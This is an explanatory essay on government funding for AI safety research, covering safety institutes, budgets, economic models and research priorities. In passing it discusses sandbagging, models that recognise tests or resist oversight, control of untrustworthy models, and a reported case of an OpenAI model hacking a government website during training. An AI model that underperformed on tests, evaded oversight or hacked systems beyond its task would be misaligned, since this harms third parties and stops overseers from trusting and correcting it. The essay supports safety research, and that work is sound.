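# Public investment in AI safety research, and the governance tools governments still lack

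## Why a government would pay for AI safety research

Public investment in AI safety research is government spending on work that makes advanced AI systems easier to assess, align with their operators' intentions, secure or control. It pays for university grants, computing power and public laboratories whose staff test AI models. Britain and the United States each founded a government body for this work in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Japan, Canada, Singapore, South Korea, France and Australia have since founded similar bodies.

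AI safety research mainly concerns *frontier models*, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models by running enormous quantities of text and other data through specialised chips. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers inside the model, and nobody specifies the resulting behaviour in advance. Developers therefore cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and researchers often cannot trace why it gave a particular output, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts.

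So people run *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation may consist of a few hundred questions on virology, or a mock company network that the model is told to break into. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for inputs that get around a model's safeguards. A red team with little time or access often misses faults, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

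*Safety research* includes making such tests, but it covers much more. Some researchers work on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings. Others work on control, which means getting useful work out of a model safely even if the model is untrustworthy. Most other AI research aims to make models more capable, but the two kinds of research overlap. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it a better product.

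An *AI safety institute* (some governments say "security institute") is a state body that tests frontier models and does or funds safety research. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before public release, briefs officials in Britain and allied countries, does its own research and gives grants. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until October 2026.

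The idea slightly predates the institutes. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments measure AI continuously, much as they measure inflation. They predicted that otherwise companies would know increasingly more than officials about AI, new systems would surprise policymakers, and governments would pass hurried, imprecise laws. Under their proposal, governments would test systems any customer could buy, without privileged access to companies' secrets. AISI goes considerably further by testing systems before release.

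### From money to action

A research grant does not protect anyone by itself. Research produces a method, and somebody in government then needs the *technical capability* to use it, meaning the staff, computing power, access and methods that let a state assess AI systems itself rather than rely on the developer's word. With that capability, officials can produce evidence about a particular model. To respond to that evidence, they need a *governance instrument*, which is a legal power, institution or technical mechanism through which a government can act on what it knows, and someone then has to use it.

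Suppose a ministry gives a university £4 million to develop a way to detect sandbagging, which is when a model scores below its real ability on a test. After two years, the university has a method that works. If the ministry employs nobody who can run it, the grant has produced a journal article, but the ministry still can't test models for sandbagging itself.

Suppose the ministry has also hired a testing team and bought it chips. If the developer of the next frontier model refuses access, the team cannot use its testing method on that model. If the developer agrees, the team may find that the model can break into hospital networks, a skill the developer's own tests had missed. If no law lets an official delay the release, the team can report the finding but the government cannot act on it in time. If the law exists but nobody has settled who decides, or on what evidence, the model goes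 on sale before the lawyers resolve those questions.

The loss is rarely total, since the developer may read the article and adopt the method. But the company alone then decides what to do about the result, which is the situation the ministry set out to change. Legal power is also of little use without evidence, because an official who is allowed to halt a release but cannot test the model has to guess whether to halt it.

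### Why companies on their own would do too little

The economic case for public money starts from the fact that safety research can benefit companies that didn't pay for it. A company that finds a better way to detect deception in a model pays the whole cost up front. If it publishes the method, its rivals can use it for free. If it keeps the method secret, it protects its investment, but other companies' models don't improve. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects the combination of fixed early costs and benefits to rivals to result in too little exploratory safety research. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and has an interest in the remedy he proposes, but his explanation is the standard economic argument for public research grants.

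Developers also don't bear all the harm their models cause. If a model helps someone make fake intimate images, for example, most of the harm falls on the victim. The victims may not be customers at all. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, it emerged in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training. Some harms may also be larger than a company can pay for, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can lose only the $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to consider the other nine tenths of the harm.

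Customers and governments could still reward caution if they could see it, but mostly they cannot. Developers know what data they trained on, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the model to check, because training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

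Competition makes this worse, because a company that tests for three more months may lose its market to one that does not. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this pressure with three companies that each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. A faster company tends to win more of a commercial prize, but speed also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three.

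Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of danger; a total of 0.12 means a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. If there were no prize, and future profits were discounted at 0.25 percent a month, the three companies acting as one would accept another month's delay if it lowered the hazard by at least 0.0025. A company acting alone counts only a third of the danger it creates, so it would require a reduction of 0.0075. At the racing speed that Gan assumes, a month's delay would lower the hazard by 0.083, eleven times that threshold, yet the companies still refuse it. In the model, only the contest for the prize can explain their refusal. The critical period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, lasts 18 months when the companies race and would last 69 months under a common rule on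 speed.

None of those figures is an estimate. Gan took the 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the competition to make the companies choose the assumed speed. The model therefore cannot show that real companies race this hard.

Gan's results still suggest that funding alone would not be enough. If every company raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to only 53.6 percent, while the common rule would reduce it to 4.1 percent. The effect of the extra research is small partly because Gan assumes steeply diminishing returns, with five times the computing power speeding up safety learning by only about 60 percent. A public programme that found more efficient methods could reduce the risk further.

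These four market failures need different remedies. The benefits that research brings to a company's rivals are a reason for governments to fund it. Harm to outsiders is mainly a reason for liability or rules, hidden information is a reason for public testers, and a race is a reason for limits that bind everyone. Grants directly address only the first problem, and they help with the others only when the research leads to action.

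Direct evidence is also limited. Gan's model is theoretical, and the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) acknowledged that nobody had yet studied safety investment in the AI market directly. The report based its concern on economic theory and studies of other fields.

### What a state needs for its own purposes

A government would have a reason to pay for safety research even if companies spent exactly the right amount on it, because a government cannot regulate AI systems, buy them or negotiate over them unless it can assess them.

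Some existing rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, so the threshold catches less than it once did, and a regulator with no technical staff will be slow to notice. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it exists. Negotiators need technical knowledge too, because they have to judge what a rival state's models can do before deciding what a promise about them is worth.

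People who dislike regulation make the argument too. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* praises the Trump administration for repealing AI rules. It also argues that only the federal government can comprehensively assess AI systems for abilities that matter to national security, evaluate foreign AI and choose what agencies should buy, but that the government lacks the staff and mandate to do so. The institute wants forecasters in government partly so that officials can remove rules in time. Its example is the electricity shortage that now holds back data centres, which it believes a small office could have predicted years earlier.

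### The case for leaving it to industry

Unreliable AI is hard to sell. A travel agency whose chatbot gives customers wrong legal advice about cancellations loses money and reputation, so it will pay for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes this case with one company that provides a model and several competing firms that build it into their services. A firm's cost per unit sold is *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*, where *n* is the effective amount of data used in safety training, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b*/*n*^*β* is the cost of the remaining accidents. As *n* grows, the accident cost falls quickly at first and then slowly, and *β* determines the rate.

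A safer model makes a business built on it cheaper to run, so a firm that invests in safety can take customers from its rivals. Competition generally pushes these firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The model's provider, however, may invest too little, because its safety training benefits every firm, but the provider recovers only part of that gain in the fees it negotiates.

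Gan and Tsoy reach opposite conclusions about competition because they study different harms. Tsoy excludes catastrophes and studies errors that cause measurable financial losses. Competition seems to improve safety when customers can see the harm and leave. The problem is harm that is rare, enormous or borne by people who aren't customers.

Developers are well placed to do safety research because they hold the models and employ many of the people who understand them best. Their internal models can be well ahead of anything an outside researcher can use, so a public laboratory without access may end up studying outdated problems. Developers also already pay for some safety work. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risk as their models improve.

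According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, and support from Microsoft and others helped bring the fund to more than £27 million. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* also reports up to £200 million of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a British biosecurity programme. That larger figure overstates the companies' support for AI safety research, because the credits are access to their own products and the programme is for defence against pathogens, not for making models safer. Still, a careless government grant could easily pay for work that a company would have done anyway.

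The law might induce companies to do more safety research. If courts made developers pay for the damage they cause, and the state required them to insure against it, they would pay yearly premiums for the risk of a remote disaster, and careful companies could reduce theirs. Insurers have funded safety research before. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. For AI, Trout favours a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, that would cover catastrophes and pool research that no single company wants to pay for. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that developers do joint safety research even without such an insurer, but competition law and distrust between companies are obstacles.

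This is a serious alternative to some public spending, but it would still depend on government. Trout himself thinks the insurer is unlikely to appear unless legislators require it. Insurance covers accidents, but the police would still have to deal with deliberate misuse by the insured. The American nuclear industry's liability insurance did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Trout also expects insurers to neglect speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to the products they cover, and he considers public grants essential.

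### What industry research covers and what it leaves out

In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) expects companies to fix the failures that cost them money soon, such as poor customer service or a crashing self-driving car. He expects gaps in three areas: costly basic research into how abilities emerge in models, protection of AI infrastructure against attack by foreign states, and failures that arise when many AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) interact. His list fits well with what the economic models and Trout's account of insurance imply.

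| Kind of research | Would companies pay for it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong, toxic or harmful answers in products on sale | Largely yes | Customers notice and can leave (Tsoy) |
| Refinement of established training methods | Largely yes | The methods are central to current products (Trout) |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities; control of untrustworthy models | In part | Liability and compulsory insurance could raise it (Trout) |
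| Security against attack by foreign states | In part | It takes years, and companies may fail to coordinate (Kraprayoon) |
| Basic understanding of how abilities emerge | Too little | High cost, little immediate return (Kraprayoon) |
| Interactions among many agents | Too little | Nobody is clearly liable (Kraprayoon) |
| New designs that are safe from the start | Too little | No bearing on existing products (Trout) |
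| Assessment independent of the developer | No | A company cannot be its own outside examiner |

The entries are judgments, since nobody has measured these gaps, and some would change if the law did. If a legislature required developers to insure against catastrophe, companies would probably pay for more of the testing and control work, and a government could move its grants elsewhere. Work on designs that aren't used in any product would still need public or charitable money.

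## Deciding how much to spend

Few governments publish a separate figure for AI safety research. Most publish their AI safety institute's budget, which also covers testing and advice to officials, but these budgets are still the best place to start.

### What governments spend now

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the British government pledged £240 million to AISI in its 2025 spending review, which set departmental budgets several years ahead. Spread over four years, that would be £60 million a year, or about $80 million. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* supports this figure, putting the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of AISI's annual budget. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, puts AISI's budget at almost six times the American centre's, so $60 to $80 million a year is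 a safer estimate.

In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for this money, though it spreads a smaller sum, for research on AI's economic effects, over three years. The £120 million would raise AISI's annual budget by about two thirds if spread over three years, or triple it if spent in one.

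The American centre, CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In the statement that accompanied the 2026 law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress set a minimum for NIST's AI research as a whole ("no less than" $55 million) but a maximum for the centre's part of it ("up to" $10 million).

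For fiscal 2027 the administration asked to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The $11 million is NIST's figure, which is $1 million above the one in the law. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

Congress has not settled the matter. The House version gives the laboratories $725.4 million but does not specify the centre's share. A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, but a bill of this type normally only authorises spending, so the centre would still need an appropriation to receive the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing its 2027 bill for debate on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began.

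Canada, Singapore and Australia have announced smaller sums. The table leaves out four other bodies because their costs are mixed with those of their hosts, which makes them harder to compare. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, Japan and South Korea placed their institutes inside larger public agencies, and China's counterpart is a network of existing institutions.

| Body | Published sum | Date | Source |
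|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | £240 million over several years | 2025 | Pinsent Masons |
| UK: AISI, additional | £120 million, no period given | October 2026 | HM Treasury |
| US: CAISSI | $10 million a year | Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | FedScoop |
| US: CAISSI, requested | $28 million | Fiscal 2027 | Gates and Szakal |
| US: CAISSI, proposed law | $20 million a year | June 2026 | FedScoop |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | April 2024 | Canadian federal budget |
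| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre, later the country's AI safety institute | S$50 million | 2022 | Singapore government |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | December 2025 | Australia's National AI Plan |

### How much of it is for safety research

Announcements tend to put safety research under the same heading as two other kinds of spending. Resilience spending makes a country harder to hurt with AI but doesn't change the AI itself. General AI spending goes to chips, start-ups and training.

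The British package of October 2026 has all three. The news agency Reuters reported it as $800 million of AI security funding. After the Budget, techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association, counted more than £700 million in total, of which it classed £415 million as AI security. Most of the £415 million is for resilience:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
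- £70 million for a centre that finds weak points in the country's computer systems
- £60 million for automated cyber defence

Those projects may well be worth the money. A laboratory that spots an outbreak early is useful whether or not a chatbot helped cause it, but it doesn't make any model easier to test or control. Only AISI's £120 million clearly goes to a body that does that work. That is 29 percent of the "AI security" money and about 17 percent of the package.

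Some items are hard to classify as safety spending. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Its main job is emergency response, though its investigators should learn a lot about how agents fail. Another £60 million will buy research from companies on problems ranging from health care to AI security. Counting both in full would bring the safety total to £220 million, still less than a third of the package.

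Public spending on AI in general is larger than spending on safety research. The UK government plans to spend £400 million just on new chips for the national AI supercomputer. Safety researchers may get time on the machine, but only if someone reserves it for them.

Even CAISI's small budget is only partly for safety. Under the 2027 request, the centre would test AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, study Chinese models, and promote the global adoption of American AI.

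### Comparison with the companies

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. That is roughly $83 million an hour. The four companies would spend the equivalent of AISI's annual budget in about an hour, CAISI's in seven minutes, and AISI's extra £120 million (about $160 million) in just under two hours.

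AISI's $80 million is 0.011 percent of the companies' planned spending, or one dollar for every $9,000. CAISSI's $10 million is one dollar for every $72,500. The British, American and Canadian institutes together cost a little under $100 million a year, or about 0.013 percent.

These ratios are mainly evidence about competition for inputs, because an institute that needs chips and engineers has to bid against these companies. Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12 billion in 2025, Reuters reported, about 75 times the whole addition to AISI's budget. The ratios do not show that governments spend too little, because companies' capital spending buys buildings and chips that serve hundreds of millions of customers, testing a model costs far less than building one, and the comparison omits what companies spend on safety themselves.

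### A fixed share of research budgets

The simplest way to decide how much to spend on AI safety research is to set it as a share of other spending. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The advantage of a share over a fixed sum is that spending on safety doubles when spending on capabilities doubles, without anyone having to argue for the increase.

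The published budgets are far below a third. In the United States, the National Security Commission on AI wanted the government to spend $32 billion on non-defence AI research by fiscal 2026. Actual spending has been about a tenth of that, according to *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). A third of $3.2 billion would be just over $1 billion, roughly a hundred times CAISSI's budget. Federal science agencies also fund some safety research, but they would have to fund about $1 billion of it to close that gap. Canada's 2024 budget gave its institute C$50 million of a C$2.4 billion AI package, about 2 percent.

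Companies have not clearly done better. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very capable AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and former employees told Fortune that the team had never received close to that amount.

Nobody had a duty to follow the one-third proposal, which is probably much of the reason it wasn't followed. It would also be hard to enforce, because safety research overlaps with product improvement and a company could get much closer to a third by relabelling work it already does. The figure comes from a judgment about the balance between safety and capabilities, not from an estimate of what the research would cost or achieve.

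### A cost-benefit calculation

Economists would start with the harm the money might prevent. When governments decide whether a safer road junction is worth building, they use the *value of a statistical life*, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use figures around that size.

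The same method gives a break-even point for safety research. Let *C* be the cost of a programme, *N* the number of people at risk and *v* the value of a statistical life. The programme is worth its cost if it lowers the probability that everyone dies by at least *C* / (*N* × *v*).

At $10 million each, the lives of the roughly 330 million people in the United States are worth $3.3 quadrillion (3.3 × 10^15). Counting only those lives, an $84 million programme breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 2.5 in 100 million, which is $84 million divided by $3.3 quadrillion.

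This test is too easy to pass. If the government instead spent $725 billion, as much as the four companies' capital plans, the spending would break even if it lowered the risk by about 2.2 in 10,000. Someone who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone could easily believe that so much money would lower the risk by more than that. Because the potential loss is so large, almost any budget passes, and so does almost any rival use of the money that someone can connect to extinction.

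The programme would have to lower the risk by 2.5 in 100 million, but the calculation contains no evidence that it lowers the risk at all. Nobody has measured the effect of a year of safety research, and no experiment could detect an effect that small. The effect might be zero if the grants pay for work that companies would have done anyway. It might even be negative if the research makes models more capable, or if a weak test leads officials to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

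Another problem is that the $10 million figure is inferred from the modest sums people pay to avoid small risks. Multiplying it by the whole population gives about 110 times the country's annual output, more than the country could ever pay.

The method works better on smaller harms. If a cyberattack would cost $10 billion, the same $84 million breaks even only if it lowers the probability of the attack by 0.84 percentage points. That is a demanding requirement, but officials can debate it using evidence about how many serious flaws the testers found last year, how many the developers fixed, and whether the developers would have found them anyway. Officials need the extinction argument, which rests on a probability that nobody can check, only if the programme fails to break even on ordinary harms.

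### Jones's model of optimal spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its annual output, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think AI poses a risk at least that large over the next decade, so Jones asks whether similar spending could make sense.

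Jones roughly calculates that, at $10 million per statistical life, a person would pay $100,000 to remove a 1 percent risk of death. That amount is more than a year's output per person in the United States, or about 5 percent of output a year if the danger is spread over 20 years. This assumes that the money removes the whole risk, so Jones built a model in which the spending may not remove all of it.

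In the model, society divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk. More spending lowers the probability of catastrophe, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. Society should keep spending until the next dollar would do as much good as consumption. At that point

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *L*

where *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing risk and *δ* is the remaining probability of catastrophe. *L* is the value of people's future lives, measured in years of present consumption. *η* measures effectiveness: it is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.

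Some illustrative numbers (not Jones's) show how the result depends on the effectiveness of spending. Suppose the risk is 1 percent and a life is worth 150 years of consumption. If 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its level, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 150 = 0.015, and society should spend about 1.5 percent of its income. If the spending is a tenth as effective, society should spend about 0.15 percent.

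Jones varied the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of output a year was justified, even when he gave no weight to future generations. The best amount can range from zero, if spending can't reduce the risk, to far above 5 percent, if the risk is high and spending is effective. For the United States, 1 percent of output is about $300 billion a year, or 30,000 times CAISSI's budget.

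The model improves on the break-even calculation because it accounts for effectiveness and diminishing returns. But nobody knows the value of *η*, the number that matters most, so Jones had to assume values for it. His result also isn't a recommendation to give researchers $300 billion. The pandemic "spending" in his comparison was mostly lost output, and the nearest equivalent in AI might be the income a country gives up by developing the technology more slowly.

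### Costing the tasks

A budget office would more naturally start with a list of jobs to be done. Most American proposals that go beyond the present request would give the centre between $50 million and $100 million a year, and a made-up example shows how the cost of such a list can reach that range.

Suppose Congress wants the centre to test ten frontier models a year for three dangers, which makes 30 tests. If each test takes five people two months, the testing needs 25 full-time staff. If the centre also employs 50 researchers to develop better tests and 25 people to run secure computers and handle administration, it has 100 staff, who cost $35 million at $350,000 each, including overheads. Computing at $1 million per test adds $30 million, and $15 million in outside grants brings the total to $80 million.

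The method's strength is that people can challenge any of those inputs without having to agree on the probability of extinction. If companies release twice as many models, the centre needs 25 more testers and another $30 million of computing, so the budget rises to about $119 million. If a test needs only $200,000 of computing, the original budget falls to $56 million.

The American debate has mostly skipped this step. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind H.R. 9363, believes the centre will eventually need close to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and about 25 other organisations asked Congress to give NIST and the centre more money than the year before, but did not specify an amount.

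A legislature can use costing to estimate the price of testing ten models, but not to decide whether to test ten or thirty. Agencies also like long lists of items to fund. Officials can use the break-even calculation to check each item. They would state which harm it should make less likely and by how much, and drop any item for which they have no plausible answer.

### How fast an institute can use more money

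All of these methods assume that more money buys more safety research. In the short run it may not, because three things the research needs are scarce.

Experienced researchers are the hardest to get. The America First Policy Institute puts the normal ceiling on federal pay at $195,200, or $250,600 for a few senior posts, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000. New officials may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the centre could use more resources and should recruit experts for temporary "tours of duty". A bigger budget only partly helps if the law still caps salaries, and hiring from a company's safety team doesn't increase the total number of safety researchers.

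Computing power is easier to buy, though not cheap. Private companies own almost 94 percent of the computing power for AI in the United States, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers. The main public programme for outside researchers, the National AI Research Resource, supported more than 600 research and education projects in its two-year pilot but met only a fraction of the demand, as Frazier and Rozenshtein note. Private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the programme. Some safety methods are expensive to run, such as Anthropic's technique for translating a model's internal calculations into ordinary language, which takes vast amounts of computing power. Government testers who handle classified information also need secure machines, which are in short supply.

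Money may not be able to buy access to the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. AISI's budget did not help with that. By mid-October the British AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest models, after talks with the developers and the American government, according to *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (WAM, 2026). AISI costs about £5 million a month, and it has to pay its staff whether or not it can test the newest models.

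These limits are a reason to increase budgets in steps, but not a good reason to wait. Researchers will not leave secure jobs for posts that may disappear at the next budget, and universities will not train doctoral students on one-year grants. A government could promise money for five years and release each year's increase once the institute has filled its posts, secured its computing and obtained the access it needs. If the institute fills only 60 of 100 posts, the finance ministry can hold back the money for the other 40 and raise the pay cap before it increases the budget again.

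## Choosing which research to fund, and how to pay for it

A government with a budget for AI safety research must divide it among projects that would help in different ways. A harder cyber test could help officials assess a model due next month, while a better training method might make models more trustworthy in ten years.

### What each kind of research would let a government do

Officials can already test a model, but they often can't tell what its score predicts about its behaviour in the real world. Researchers in the science of evaluation are trying to solve this problem. With better tests, a regulator could set a limit on a dangerous ability and defend that limit when a company disputes it.

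Alignment research tries to make models do what their operators intend. A ministry can test an AI system on 10,000 old benefit claims, but it has no accepted way to tell how the system will treat a claim unlike any of them. Better alignment methods would give the ministry a reason to trust the system with new cases, and a regulator could require developers to use those methods.

Interpretability would help when a test result has two explanations. For example, a model that fails a virology exam may lack the knowledge or may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), and a tester who could reliably read the model's internal workings would know which.

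An AI agent can send emails, move money and write software. After an attack, investigators may not know which agent was responsible or who was running it. Research on monitoring would help them trace an agent to its operator, as police trace a car by its number plate. It would also help an agency stop one of its own AI agents halfway through a task.

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. Spies who copy them can run the model without its safeguards, whatever the developer has promised. Security research would help a government enforce restrictions on a dangerous model.

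Verification research would let a government check whether a rival is keeping its promises about AI development. Resilience projects, such as fixing software flaws quickly, would limit harm even from models that the government can't test or regulate.

### The case for resilience

Suppose ten AI models could help someone make a dangerous virus. If regulators make nine of them safe, an attacker can still use the tenth. If the companies that sell custom DNA check every order for dangerous sequences, the check works whichever model the attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses no AI.

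Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, strengthen this argument. Users can remove the safeguards, and no authority can recall a model once people have copied it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, keeping a dangerous ability out of closed models delays public access to it by a year at most, and the delay helps most if people use it to build defences.

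Resilience is useful even if the feared AI harms never occur. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, uses this as one of its criteria for choosing policies and recommends more investment in cyber and biological defences.

Defences have limits, however. An attacker may need only one of the thousands of flaws a defender has to fix, and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than downloading a model. The Institute for Progress itself warns that faster AI progress could leave too little time to prepare.

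Resilience spending can also crowd out other research. In Britain's October 2026 package, most of the "AI security" money went to resilience. A government could avoid this by weighing funding for a disease laboratory against other public health projects and keeping a separate budget for research on AI models.

### How experts rank the options

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss research priorities. A committee had drafted a document from existing research agendas, and the participants commented on it over several rounds. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) covers research on assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release, but doesn't rank these areas.

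A second meeting in May 2026 added resilience as a separate area because incidents of misuse and malfunction had increased. The 2026 document by Bengio and colleagues also identifies work that recent events have made urgent, including safety methods for open-weight models and ways to test and oversee models that recognise tests or resist oversight.

The range of participants is the main reason to take these documents seriously. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei contributed in 2026. Both documents also identify research that rivals could share with little disadvantage to themselves, such as methods for assessing risk, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on air safety. But a consensus document tends to include everything its participants care about, which is more than a finance ministry can fund.

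O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, did produce a ranking. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of research, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent rated only areas they knew, on a scale from 1 to 5, by how far they agreed with two statements:

- **Importance:** solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing more than $10 billion.
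- **Tractability:** another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

An area's "promise" is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25. The table shows some of the results, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
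| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.2 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.2 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
| Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.6 |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.5 |
| Security of model weights | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 14.6 |
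| Access control | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.1 |

The exact order of the areas means little, because only three people rated the importance of the top one, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its promise score would have fallen to 18.4 and its rank from first to sixth. The result for hidden abilities is more reliable because 16 people rated that area. Respondents also rated their own specialities, which may explain why 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable.

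The broader pattern is more convincing. Six of the top ten areas involve tests for dangerous capabilities, and the five areas on which respondents agreed most all involve evaluation, monitoring or detection. Security work scored high on importance but low on tractability, so a government that relied only on the "promise" scores would underfund it. The low tractability score is probably due to how little protection $10 million buys a data centre against a foreign state. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for security, and smaller grants now for independent testing.

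*AI Preparedness*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, scored more than 40 policies for Europe against five possible futures, from one in which AI progress stalls to one in which AI automates its own development. Basic safety science and research on making models harder to misuse were both among the six most urgent policies. These are one organisation's judgments, but they suggest that the case for safety research doesn't depend on a single forecast.

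### Four questions to ask about a proposal

Funders choosing among fifty proposals need more than a ranking of fields, since strong fields also attract weak projects. Four questions help sort the proposals.

**Would a company pay for it anyway?** Given what industry already covers, companies would probably pay for a project to make chatbots invent fewer facts, but probably not for a study of how agents from rival companies interact. On this test, the study has the stronger case for public funding.

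**Would it also speed up capabilities?** This is a risk even in the survey's top area, where one respondent worried that better forecasts of what larger models can do would help developers build them. A funder can sometimes choose a safer version of the question. For example, a forecast of when models will be able to attack a power grid is more useful to a regulator than to a product team.

**Could an official use the result?** A theorem about idealised agents may be useful in fifteen years, while a program that detects sandbagging could be used next week. In some areas, useful methods already exist. Bengio and colleagues consider the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images fairly mature, and see standards and adoption as the main remaining obstacles. More research there would probably achieve less than a rule requiring companies to use the existing methods.

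AI safety research may be out of date before its grant ends. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), AI institutes estimated in early 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace held throughout a three-year grant, those tasks would become about 200 times longer, and a test that was hard at the start would be trivial by the end. Researchers can release early versions of their work every few months, or work on problems that will outlast the current models.

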